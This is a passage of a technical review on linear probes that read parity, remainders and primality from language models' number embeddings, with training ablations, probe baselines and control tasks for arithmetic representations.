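In the most direct study of these properties, *Learning Mathematical Properties of Integers*, Ryskina and Knight (2021) used word vectors. They trained logistic regressions on the integers from 1 to 1,000 and tested them on those from 1,001 to 2,000. This is a harder test than holding out random numbers, because every test number lies outside the training range. They compared vectors learned from English text with vectors learned from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which includes sequences such as the primes and the Fibonacci numbers. The table shows accuracy for some of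 the vectors.

| Vectors | Even | Divisible by 3 | Divisible by 4 | Prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 50% | 67% | 75% | 87% |
| GloVe, English text | 76% | 47% | 71% | 84% |
| FastText, English text | 61% | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| LSTM, OEIS | 93% | 71% | 81% | 95% |
| FastText without digit information, OEIS | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The vectors trained on English text do no better than always giving the same answer, except on parity, where GloVe and, less clearly, FastText do better. The OEIS vectors do far better, although they were trained on only about 13 million numbers, compared with 840 billion tokens for GloVe.

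The perfect score for primality could arise without any test for divisors. The OEIS contains many lists of primes, so primes regularly appear next to each other, and methods like FastText give similar vectors to items that appear in similar contexts. The probe can then recognise 1,009 as prime because it appears near other primes. Ryskina and Knight also averaged the vectors of 73, 97 and 83 and looked for the nearest other numbers. With vectors from the OEIS, five of the first six were prime (79, 71, 67, 89 and 103, with 77 as the exception). With vectors from text, the first six were 82, 81, 78, 84, 76 and 79, all numbers of about the same size.

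This is good evidence that training data can put a property such as primality into number embeddings, and it makes training data a more plausible explanation for DeepSeek-V3's results. But ordinary text has much less of this kind of information than a database of number sequences.

Most of the work on language models themselves concerns the last digit. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied attention components that turn an item into the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They trained a linear probe to predict the remainder mod 10 of number tokens from the output of the first feed-forward layer in Pythia-1.4B, an open model. The probe then gave the correct remainder for 94 of 102 items such as number words, months and letters. For example, it gave 2 for both "February" and "twelve".

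These words contain no digits, so the probe can't be reading the last digit off the text. Most of them have positions below 10 in their sequence, where the probe only has to link a word like "February" with 2. But roughly a third have higher positions, and the probe made eight errors in total, so it must have been right on most of these higher positions too. Gould and colleagues also ran a sparse autoencoder, which breaks vectors into a few components without using labels. It found ten components that each respond to one last digit, and they pointed in much the same directions as the probe's rows, with an average cosine of 0.71. Probes for mod 7 and mod 12 did worse than the one for mod 10.

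*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (October 2026) probes a model fine-tuned on arithmetic for remainders modulo 2, 5, 10 and 100. These probes don't help with moduli 3 or 7.

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no probe for primality in a pretrained language model. The closest work is *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025), which examines a small transformer trained only to compute remainders of powers. It plots the number embeddings along the two or three directions in which they vary most, with primes and composites in different colours. The plots show no distinct clusters before grokking, when a model that has memorised its training examples starts to get new ones right, and one larger cluster afterwards. Such plots can easily miss a property that a linear probe could read, because the probe can also use directions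 in which the embeddings vary little.

The search also found no layer-by-layer results for parity or divisibility in pretrained models. Fu and colleagues tested only the embeddings and one middle layer. Levy and Geva's digit probe did poorly on early layers, even though mod 10 scores from embeddings are near-perfect. These results are compatible because Levy and Geva's probe had to get every digit of the number right. For number words, the same probe was most accurate at layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose towards the last layers, but their probe predicted a digit of the answer, which the model still had to compute.

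For remainders of a number in the input, probe accuracy seems more likely to stay flat across layers. Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe for a number's value on one layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama at a time, tested it on all the others, and found that the representation shifts only slightly from layer to layer. If parity is part of that representation, a probe should read it about equally well throughout the middle layers, and the highest-scoring layer would be weak evidence of where the model uses it.

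## Training experiments on where readable remainders come from

Comparing already trained models can't show what makes a remainder readable, so Fu and colleagues also trained models from scratch, changing one factor at a time.

Their standard model is a transformer with 12 layers and about 300 million parameters. They trained it with Llama-3's tokenizer for one pass over a sample of about 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The model uses the same embeddings for input and output, so it uses the vector for "84" both when 84 appears in the input and when it computes how likely 84 is as the next token.

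Each kappa is an average over the 30 probe runs described in the first section. These runs repeat the probe but not the language model's training, so a difference of a few points between two models could be due to chance.

On unaltered text, the standard model reached a kappa of 96.1% for parity, 63.5% for mod 5 and 85.4% for mod 10. Remainders mod 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance. The mod 5 score is surprisingly low given that the last digit determines the remainder mod 5. The mod 10 probe was right for 87% of the numbers, but the mod 5 probe was right for only 71%. The embeddings may hold part of the last digit in a wave with period 10, which places the digits around a circle. Two digits with the same remainder mod 5, such as 4 and 9, lie opposite each other on that circle, so a linear probe for mod 5 gets no information from this wave.

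### Removing information from the text

To find out what the model learns remainders from, Fu and colleagues trained it again on the same text with some of the information about numbers removed. They did this in four ways:

- *Short context.* They cut the text into windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens, and the model couldn't look beyond its window. With two tokens, it can learn only which token tends to follow which.
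- *Isolation.* They left the text unchanged but divided it into segments with at most k number tokens each, and blocked attention between segments. The borders lie halfway through the text between two numbers. With k = 1, the model never sees two number tokens together.
- *Swapped numbers.* They left the words in place and replaced the numbers with a run of consecutive numbers from other documents. A sequence such as 10, 20, 30 can survive this, but the numbers no longer have anything to do with the words around them.
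- *Resampled numbers.* They replaced each number token with a random one, drawn according to how often each occurs in the whole text. This preserves the frequencies and nothing else.

The accuracies in the table follow from the kappas.

| Training text | Kappa for mod 10 | Last digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 87% |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2% | 79% |
| 64-token context | 72.0% | 75% |
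| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0% | 58% |
| 8-token context | 51.7% | 57% |
| 4-token context | 47.4% | 53% |
| At most 1 number per segment | 45.0% | 51% |
| 2-token context | 40.6% | 47% |
| Swapped numbers | 28.8% | 36% |
| Resampled numbers | chance | about 10% |

The words next to a number evidently carry a good deal of information about its last digit, since a context of two tokens is enough for a kappa of 40.6%. In English ordinals, for example, "st" follows 21 and 31, while "th" follows 24 and 84 (this example isn't from the paper). The order of numbers also carries some information, since the kappa for swapped numbers isn't zero.

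Fu and colleagues conclude that the model learns remainders from several sources: the words near a number, the wider context and the other numbers in it. The contribution of other numbers is hard to measure with these runs. A segment with one number contains less text than a segment with eight, so some of the improvement from 45.0% to 77.2% may come from the additional words. The tokenizer also splits 1998 into 199 and 8, and with k = 1 these two tokens end up in different segments, so the model loses access to the rest of the same number as well as to other numbers. Cutting the text at random places into segments of the same lengths would be a useful control.

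Parity is less sensitive than the last digit. With one number per segment, its kappa was still 85.9%, about ten points below the original.

The Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 stayed almost the same through all these changes. They appear even without a model, in a count of how often each number occurs in the text. Writers prefer round numbers, so 50 and 100 are more common than 51 and 101, and this preference repeats every ten numbers. A language model has to learn these frequencies to predict the next token, which presumably affects its embeddings. But a number's frequency is not a reliable indicator of its last digit. The number 10 is far more common than 990, although both end in 0, and frequency hardly distinguishes 83 from 87.

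### The LSTM and other architectures

Fu and colleagues next kept the text the same and changed the type of network. Besides the transformer, they trained a 12-layer LSTM and two recent recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which carry a running summary of the text from token to token. They also computed classical word vectors from the same text, using word2vec and PPMI. PPMI is a table of how much more often words occur together than chance would predict.

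They trained the first three networks with two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. AdamW, the usual choice, sets the step size for each weight separately. Muon, a newer one, balances each update across a whole weight matrix.

| Model | Kappa for mod 10, Muon | Kappa for mod 10, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
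| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | not trained | near 0% |

PPMI reached 27.1% and word2vec 29.3%, without either optimizer comparison.

Muon helped the transformer and Gated DeltaNet, while Mamba-2 did 3.4 points better with AdamW, a difference too small to mean much without repeated training runs. Hugging Face's *convergent llama 300M muon isolate*, the model card for one of the runs, lists Muon only for the weight matrices inside the network and AdamW for the embeddings. In this comparison, the choice of optimizer could therefore affect the embeddings only indirectly, through what the rest of the network learned to do with them.

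The LSTM is the clearest example of a model with spikes but no readable remainders. It had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its Fisher ratio, which measures how well the best single direction separates the remainders, was about a hundred times smaller. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the token frequencies, and Fu and colleagues suggest that its embeddings contain little about numbers beyond how common they are.

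A smaller LSTM with 4 layers failed in the same way, so the researchers attribute the failure to the architecture rather than to a lack of capacity. This test is weak, because removing two thirds of the layers won't help a network that lacks capacity. The 12-layer LSTM also had only 101 million parameters outside its embeddings, compared with 189 million for the transformer.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Fu and colleagues added residual connections to the 12-layer LSTM, so that each layer adds its output to its input, as in a transformer. Kappa rose from chance to 85% for parity and 39% for mod 10. The condition number of the within-class scatter, which compares the largest and smallest variation among numbers with the same remainder, fell from 8,569 to 1,048.

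The fall in the condition number fits the theorem but doesn't explain the improvement. For T = 10, a condition number of 1,048 still leaves the theorem's two bounds more than 9,000 times apart, so the theorem allows both success and failure. A plausible explanation is that residual connections give the training signal a short path from the output back to the embeddings. Without that path, the LSTM may have learned little from context in general, in which case its failure isn't specific to numbers.

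In the transformer, harmonic power and probe accuracy for mod 2, 5 and 10 both rose smoothly throughout training, without the sudden jump seen in grokking.

### Learning remainders from addition

Remainders can also become readable in a model trained without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer from scratch on only additions, for 3 billion tokens, with two random seeds for each optimizer. In one version, the operands had 1 to 9 digits and could take up to three tokens. Kappas for mod 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect with both optimizers. In the other version, no operand or sum exceeded 999, so each was a single token, and the kappas stayed near chance for all moduli. A circular probe for the last digit was right on 84% of held-out numbers in the first version and 11% in the second.

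Their explanation starts from what the model has to output. Suppose the tokenizer cuts numbers into groups of three digits from the right. The first operand is then

a = a₀ + 1,000·a₁ + 1,000,000·a₂

with each group between 0 and 999, and the second operand b has the same form. In the sum, everything except a₀ + b₀ is a multiple of 1,000, so the last group of the answer is

c₀ = (a₀ + b₀) mod 1,000

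If a₀ + b₀ is 1,000 or more, a carry of 1 goes to the next group. The carry can't be larger, because a₀ + b₀ is at most 1,998. The same reasoning applies to the other groups, so

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1,000

where the carry γᵢ is 0 or 1, and γ₀ = 0. For example, 123,456,789 + 305,720,411 has the last groups 789 and 411. They add up to 1,200, which gives the output 200 and a carry of 1. The middle groups give 456 + 720 + 1 = 1,177, so the output is 177 with another carry, and the first groups give 123 + 305 + 1 = 429. The answer is 429,177,200.

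The model must therefore output "200" whether two groups add up to 200 or 1,200. This is awkward with a representation of size alone, but a wave that repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers has the same value at 200 and 1,200. In single-token addition, the sum never passes 999, so the training examples would look the same if the model were adding mod 1,111.

This explains why a wave that fits the wrap-around at 1,000 is useful, but not why the model learned periods 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues argue that the task pushes the embeddings towards high harmonic power for T = 1,000, and hence for all divisors of 1,000. But high power for 1,000 doesn't imply high power for its divisors. With 1,000 numbers, each remainder mod 1,000 belongs to only one number, so Φ₁₀₀₀ is the total spread of the embeddings. A wave that makes 37 turns over 1,000 numbers would also fit the wrap-around, but it adds nothing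 to Φ₂, Φ₅ or Φ₁₀. Short periods may have an advantage because they leave wider gaps between remainders, which makes errors from noise less likely.

The formula also depends on grouping the digits from the right. Llama-3's tokenizer groups from the left and, as *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* notes, splits 21645 into 216 and 45. For 2164 + 21645 = 23809, the last output token is "09", which is the sum mod 100 and depends on both tokens of 2164. This kind of misalignment can greatly reduce accuracy. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5, which also groups from the left, got only 8.25% of sums right when the answer had more digits than either operand. But however the tokenizer groups the digits, the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the operands, so remainders mod 10 are useful in every problem.

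### Addition with single tokens

The two versions of the task differ in more than the number of tokens. The single-token version has only about 500,000 different sums, and the model went through them roughly 1,000 times, which encourages memorisation. With AdamW, the model grokked under one seed, after about 1.6 billion tokens. Under the other seed, it never fully learned the training sums, and its accuracy on new sums stayed at chance. With Muon, the embeddings developed Fourier peaks, but at frequencies unrelated to mod 2, 5 or 10.

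A further experiment with 6-digit addition is a better test of the tokenizer, because the task stays the same. The usual spikes and readable remainders appeared when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. The comparison is still imperfect because giving each 6-digit number its own token requires close to a million embeddings, and each comes up in training far less often than it would if there were only 1,000.

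If the AdamW model that learned single-token addition had near-chance kappas, as the others did, then a transformer can learn to add numbers even when a linear probe can't read their remainders from its embeddings.

*Context Staircase* (2026), a study of how embeddings develop when training starts from very small weights, reports that parity can still emerge in plain addition with one token per number. The embeddings first lined up in numerical order, because larger operands go with larger answers. Late in training, odd and even numbers separated. This separation was shown in a plot of the main directions of variation, not with a probe tested on held-out numbers, so it isn't directly comparable with the kappas. It does suggest that the lack of a wrap-around doesn't determine whether parity emerges.

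The same study trained a model to compute x₁ + x₂ + 1 mod N. In this task, every answer is equally likely whichever number comes first, so early in training the embeddings pointed in almost the same direction and the model made no progress. The model later arranged the numbers in a ring on which each step adds 19, so that 1 is followed by 20 and then 39. Odd and even numbers mostly alternate on this ring, and a linear probe could hardly read parity from it. Modular addition can thus produce a regular circular pattern without making small remainders readable.

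### Addition in other bases

If the last digit determines which remainders are readable, those remainders should change with the base. Fu and colleagues tested this with 6-digit addition in three bases.

| Base | Remainders that the probe read perfectly | Fourier peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | mod 2, 5 and 10 | at the matching periods |
| 15 | mod 3, 5 and 15 | at the matching periods |
| 16 | none | at arbitrary frequencies |

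The base 15 result shows that remainders mod 3 are not inherently hard to learn. In base 15, the last digit determines the remainder, just as it determines parity in base 10.

The failure in base 16 is surprising because the last digit there also determines parity, and the parity of a sum depends only on the parities of the operands, so one would expect at least parity to be readable. Fu and colleagues explain the failure with the Chinese remainder theorem. A sum mod 10 splits into sums mod 2 and mod 5, and a sum mod 15 into sums mod 3 and mod 5. Since 16 is a power of 2, a sum mod 16 doesn't split into smaller independent problems this way, and they believe training then puts too little pressure on the model to learn parity.

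They didn't test this explanation, and it has a gap. If a token holds three decimal digits, the relevant modulus is 1,000, which the theorem splits into 8 and 125, not into 2 and 5. Base size is unlikely to explain the results instead, because 15 is almost as large as 16. Testing more bases would help settle the question. If their explanation is right, bases 9 and 25 should fail like base 16, while base 14 should make remainders mod 2 and mod 7 readable.

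None of these runs made remainders mod 7 or 9 readable, and mod 3 became readable only in base 15, so they don't explain why a probe can read remainders mod 3 from Llama-3-8B or mod 7 from DeepSeek-V3. Both models trained on far more than 10 billion tokens. Learning remainders from context is slow and may need more text, but no training run has tested this.

### Do readable remainders help a model learn addition?

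Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of their text-trained transformers on 6-digit and 9-digit addition, one trained on the original text and the other on the text with resampled numbers. The model trained on the original text learned both tasks much faster. They take this as a sign that readable remainders could improve performance on later tasks.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of remainders, because resampling removed nearly everything else about numbers too. In the resampled text, 84 is no more likely to occur near 85 than near 850, so the model couldn't learn the sizes of numbers from context. Each number token was random, so learning to combine several of them wouldn't have improved its predictions. Any of these losses could slow its learning of addition. Both models have the Fourier spikes, so the experiment is good evidence that the spikes alone don't give the original model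 its advantage.

Zhou and colleagues ran a narrower test on adding numbers up to 260. A model trained from random weights was less accurate than a pretrained one and showed no sign of the short waves. When they gave the randomly initialised model pretrained token embeddings, it reached perfect accuracy on the test set. This shows that the embeddings can provide the advantage without the rest of the pretrained network. But pretrained embeddings also contain the sizes of numbers, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from remainders.

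Testing the models with intermediate kappas would be an easy next step. If readable remainders speed up learning, the model with eight numbers per segment should learn addition faster than the one with a single number, and both should learn it faster than the model with swapped numbers. Even that would only be a correlation across models. A more direct test would be to remove information about the last digit from the original model's embeddings, leave information about size intact, and see whether addition takes longer to learn.

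## What untrained networks and raw digits already give a probe

When a model reads a number digit by digit, the text already contains much of what a probe looks for, so the probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Researchers can check for this by running the same probe on baselines.

| Baseline | What changes | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | the probe trains on the real labels in random order | the test procedure leaks the answers |
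| Raw digits | one-hot digits replace the model's vectors | the probe needs nothing beyond the text |
| Untrained network | the same architecture has random weights | the architecture and the text suffice |
| Control task | every token gets a fixed random label | the probe memorises a label for each token |

Shuffled labels are the least demanding of these controls. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes with shuffled labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2% on a parity task, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. Such a result doesn't show whether the information came from the text or from training, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both.

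For regressions, this control can also be too easy to beat. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) describes regressions with 4,096 weights and only 4,500 training examples. If the hidden states behaved like random vectors, a regression on shuffled labels would have an R squared of about −10 on new data, by the standard formula for least squares. Always guessing the average is a harder baseline because it gives an R squared of 0.

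Raw digits are a strong baseline even for size. A number is a weighted sum of its digits, so a linear regression on digits aligned by place value can recover it exactly. The digit count and first digit together predict the logarithm of numbers with 2 to 10 digits with an R squared of about 0.9998, as calculated earlier, and a linear probe can add their contributions.

Wallace and colleagues found that an untrained network that reads characters was "surprisingly competitive" with pretrained vectors on their number tasks. ELMo also reads characters through such a network, so much of its advantage over word2vec and GloVe may come from its design rather than its training. Random vectors with no access to the digits failed because nothing connected the numbers in the training set with those in the test set.

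### One Collatz step in base 8

Gomezjurado Gonzalez compared raw digits, an untrained network and a trained one on the same task. A transformer learned to compute one step of the Collatz map, which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. Its encoder reads the input digits and its decoder writes the output digits.

In base 8, 84 is written 124, and its half, 42, is written 52. The next number, 85, is written 125 and becomes 256, which is written 400. The inputs differ only in their last digit, but the outputs start with different digits.

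The probes were logistic regressions on the encoder's final states, averaged over the input positions. The table shows their accuracy for four properties.

| Input to the probe | n mod 16 | Carry from the last digit | Total carry depth | Leading digit of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot digits | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.863 | 0.607 |
| Random encoder | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.852 |
| Trained encoder, step 2,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
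| Trained encoder, step 160,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

In base 8, the remainder mod 16 depends only on the last digit and on whether the digit before it is odd. A linear probe can find the remainder by giving each of the 16 possible outputs one point for each of these two facts that it matches. It can read n mod 100 from the last two decimal digits in the same way.

When a model calculates 3n + 1 in base 8, the carry from the last digit depends only on that digit (it is 0 for the digits 0 to 2, 1 for 3 and 4, and 2 for 5 to 7). A probe can learn these eight cases as a list, so its perfect score is no evidence that the model has learned to carry.

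Probing for the output's leading digit does separate the trained encoder from the baselines, but the random encoder still accounts for about 63% of the improvement from 60.7% on raw digits to 99.5% on the trained encoder. A transformer with random weights combines digits nonlinearly, and a linear probe can use some of these combinations. Someone who ran only the raw-digit baseline would wrongly credit training with the whole improvement. The shuffled-label control wouldn't have revealed this either, since it scored at chance on every representation.

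The probe scored 93.9% on the trained encoder at step 2,000, long before the model generalised near step 44,000. The probe's score is therefore weak evidence of when the model learned the task.

Random layers can be useful for more than probing. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trained only the embedding layers of transformers and left all other weights random. Language models trained this way could write grammatical but largely nonsensical text.

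Gomezjurado Gonzalez also tested Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, on base-8 inputs, with the probe at the last input position. On a randomly initialised version, the probes recovered the last digit and the remainders mod 2, 4 and 8 with accuracy 1.00. For n mod 16 and the output's remainder mod 8, accuracy was between 0.73 and 0.94. These two depend on the last two digits, so attention has to bring in the second-last digit, which random attention probably does imprecisely. During pretraining, accuracy on both reached 1.00 by step 1,000 and stayed there.

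A larger version, Pythia-1.4B, solved none of the Collatz problems before fine-tuning, yet a probe decoded both of these remainders perfectly. Gomezjurado Gonzalez did not test an untrained network of that size, so it's unclear how much of the probe's accuracy came from pretraining.

### Why random networks do so well

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues say in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) that random representations encode no linguistic property, so a probe that does better on them than on trained ones is overfitting. Overfitting can't explain the Collatz results, because a random encoder that preserves the digits also preserves every property the digits determine. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar effect in untrained versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, where similarities between input embeddings persist through the random layers and leave a weak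 signal.

Immer and colleagues propose comparing representations by Bayesian evidence, which is the probability that a representation and a probe together assign to the correct labels, averaged over the probe's possible weights. It penalises probes that are more complex than the data require. In 28 tasks, they never found a random representation that scored higher than a pretrained one. However, their tasks were linguistic, and raw digits would presumably do very well on this measure too for n mod 16 in base 8.

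The number of examples a probe needs can be more informative than its final score. A classifier on the trained Collatz encoder could predict the output's leading digit after a few hundred labelled examples, while one on the random encoder remained less accurate however many examples it got. For n mod 8, the classifiers needed about the same number of examples on both encoders.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez found a similar difference after freezing the encoder and training a new decoder on it. With 1,000 training numbers, the decoder got 96% of outputs right on the trained encoder and 27% on the random one. With 50,000, it exceeded 99% on both and reached that accuracy faster on the random encoder, perhaps because the trained one had seen only shorter numbers. Training a probe on many labels could likewise hide a real difference between two networks. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description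 Length* (2020) addresses this by measuring how many bits are needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This score reflects how hard the probe is to learn as well as its errors.

### Control tasks for numbers

A probe may also do well by recognising each token and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a probe for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. They defined the probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

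On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy on the real task.

Selectivity can also differ between networks when accuracy is nearly the same. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with a random recurrent network that used ELMo's trained word vectors as input. Linear probes reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo and 96.3% on the random network, but their selectivities were 31.4 and 20.6, which suggests that the probe on the random network relied more on recognising words. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) also reports that probes on random networks rely mostly on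 word identity.

The obvious control task for numbers, giving each one a random label, fails when the probe is tested on numbers it wasn't trained on. The probe can't predict their random labels, so control accuracy is at chance and selectivity is just accuracy on the real task minus chance. The untrained Collatz encoder would then have a selectivity of about 94 points for n mod 16. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but even if it does, the network may not have learned it.

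A better control for numbers assigns a random label to each final digit. For example, numbers ending in 0, 3, 4, 7 or 9 could form one class and the rest the other. A linear probe on one-hot digits can learn any such grouping perfectly, so its selectivity for parity is 0. If a probe on a model's hidden states predicts parity more accurately than arbitrary groupings, that suggests the model has learned something about parity.

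*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls of this type, with the position in a chain of reasoning as the suspected shortcut. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The equivalent for numbers would be to shuffle labels among numbers with the same last digit. This changes nothing for parity, because all those numbers have the same label. For mod 3, it should reduce the control probe to roughly chance, so if the real probe does better, it would have to be using other digits.

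*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe. Its probe got 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test suggested the opposite. Vectors that make tokens easy to identify also make random labels easier to learn, so the control score also depends on the model. This matters less for the last-digit control, which is meant to measure how much a probe can get from the digit's identity.

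When researchers split their data by question, a probe can memorise the numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* trained its probes on 9,000 of 12,000 additions with operands from 0 to 999, so nearly every number in the test set also occurs in the training set. At the last token of the first operand, the model has not yet read the second, so questions with the same first operand have identical hidden states. A probe could therefore learn any remainder of the first operand at that position without generalising to new numbers. The published scores are from the answer position, where the hidden state also depends on the second operand, but the probe has still seen nearly every operand in training.

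### What the last token gives away

A number's last token always contains its last digit, so a perfect mod 10 score at that position may only show that the layers preserved the token's identity. The residual stream makes this likely even without training, as the random Pythia network shows.

Fu and colleagues call their test on numbers up to 999,999 harder than the one on single tokens, because the last token alone doesn't determine the number. The last token is still enough to determine the number's remainders mod 2, 5 and 10.

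A probe may be able to reach even the mod 1000 scores using little beyond the last token. In Llama-3, the last token of a six-digit number contains its last three digits. If the test numbers were spread evenly, 90% had six digits. A probe that recognised only the last token and guessed any missing digits would then get a kappa of about 91%, and the three Llama models got 88.4%, 92.1% and 92.1%. These scores are therefore weak evidence that the model carries earlier digits to the last token.

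High scores on several properties can also reflect the same information. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) studied arithmetic in three models and found that 1,445 of 1,620 candidate cases were decodable. For most pairs of concepts, the probes' directions overlapped more than expected by chance, partly because related concepts depend on the same digits. Likewise, the last digit determines parity and the remainder mod 5, so if a probe can read that digit, decoding the other two adds no information.

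The last digit is harder to read at later positions, where attention has to copy it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) used questions containing a multi-digit number, with ten copies of each that differed only in that number's last digit. At the end of the question, an ordinary probe read the digit with an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.27. A probe designed for these near-identical copies averaged 0.79 to 0.88 in three models, on question templates it had never seen. On bare additions, where the wording doesn't vary, an ordinary probe read both operands with 0.96 to 1.00 accuracy. An ordinary probe's failure at the end of questions with varied wording is therefore weak evidence that the digit is missing.

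A linear probe on raw digits should score close to chance on remainders mod 3 and 7, so a good score on the model's activations at the last token of a multi-token number would be better evidence that the model computes the remainder. Researchers would still need to compare it with the score on an untrained network, because random layers can combine digits. If they use a nonlinear probe on the model, they also need to test the same kind of probe on the raw digits, since it may be able to work out the remainders itself.

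When a number has its own token, the model's input contains no digits, so the near-perfect parity scores on Llama-3's embeddings and DeepSeek-V3's scores on mod 7 must come from training.

Later layers need a different baseline, because they receive these trained embeddings. One option is to keep the embeddings and randomise only the layers, as *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* does in one comparison. If a probe predicts parity as well from the random layers as from the trained ones, its score doesn't show that the trained layers contributed anything.

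### Primality and small divisors

A probe can score well on primality by always outputting "not prime". Only 168 of the integers from 0 to 999 are prime, so this probe is right 83.2% of the time (figures calculated for this example, not taken from a paper). Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on primes and its accuracy on non-primes, is 50%.

| Rule for calling a number prime | Primes found | Non-primes called prime | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
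|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 83.2% | 50.0% |
| Ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 166 | 234 | 76.4% | 85.3% |
| Not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | 165 | 101 | 89.6% | 93.0% |
| Not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 | 164 | 64 | 93.2% | 95.0% |

The last-digit rule correctly classifies every prime except 2 and 5. A linear probe on one-hot digits can apply this rule, so it can reach a balanced accuracy of 85.3% without a trained language model.

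The rule for 2, 3 and 5 requires information about remainders mod 3, which Llama-3-8B's embeddings contain along with parity and remainders mod 5. A linear probe could reach 93.0% by lowering a number's score for each of the three divisors it has, without any other information about primality. A primality probe therefore has to beat 93.0% to be evidence of anything more than divisibility by 2, 3 and 5.

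Ordinary accuracy can hide a probe's reliance on the last digit. Of the 100 numbers ending in 7, 46 are prime, and the share is lower for every other last digit. A probe that used only the last digit would therefore output "not prime" for every number at the usual 50% cut-off, and would seem to have learned nothing. Trained with equal weight on both classes, it would reach 85.3% balanced accuracy.

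Ryskina and Knight's results for the numbers from 1,001 to 2,000 pass this test. The rule that excludes multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7 classifies 90.5% of them correctly, while their probes reached 95% and 100% with two sets of vectors from the OEIS. Those vectors therefore contain more information about primality than small divisors provide, possibly because the database lists primes together.

### Test sets without the shortcut

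To remove the small-divisor shortcut, a researcher could use only numbers that aren't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Between 0 and 999, this leaves 165 primes and 101 non-primes. The training set needs the same filter, because a probe that can use small divisors in training may never learn anything else.

Other cues remain in this set. Calling a number prime unless it is divisible by 7 gives a balanced accuracy of 68.0%. Size also helps, since primes become rarer as numbers grow. Calling everything below 500 prime gives 57.1%. Matching each composite with a nearby prime that has the same last digit would largely remove the size cue. For example, 221 (13 × 17) could be matched with 211.

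Only 63 composites below 1,000 have no factor of 2, 3, 5 or 7, which is too few to train and test a probe well. Six-digit numbers are more suitable. The composites could be products of two three-digit primes, matched with primes of similar size and the same last digit. Probes on the raw digits and on an untrained network should then score close to chance, but the researcher would need to confirm this before testing the model.

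For remainders mod 3 or 7, keeping the last digit fixed is enough. The numbers 4, 14, 24 and so on are all even and leave remainder 4 mod 5, but their remainders mod 3 and 7 vary.

This doesn't work for parity, because all numbers with the same last digit have the same parity. Instead, a researcher could train the probe on numbers ending in 0 to 7 and test it on numbers ending in 8 or 9. A probe that has only memorised a label for each digit it was trained on has no label for 8 or 9. If it still classifies these numbers correctly, the model's vectors must represent what 8 has in common with the other even digits.

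## What models answer compared with what probes read

A model can answer a question wrongly even when a probe reads the right answer from its hidden states. Yuchi and colleagues tested seven open models with numbers in ordinary and scientific notation, and found that probes were much more accurate than the models' own answers. They conclude that the models encode more information about numbers than their answers show.

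### Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?

The models answered from a prompt that began with one solved example. The logistic regression probe described earlier, used here for comparison, did not use this example. The table shows accuracy on 1,600 held-out questions.

| Model | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |
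| Average of all seven | 57.3% | 96.4% |

The seven models answered 50.0% to 70.0% of the questions correctly, while the probes' predictions were 93.5% to 98.9% correct. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a larger model, answered 94.2% correctly, but outside researchers can't probe it because they have no access to its hidden states.

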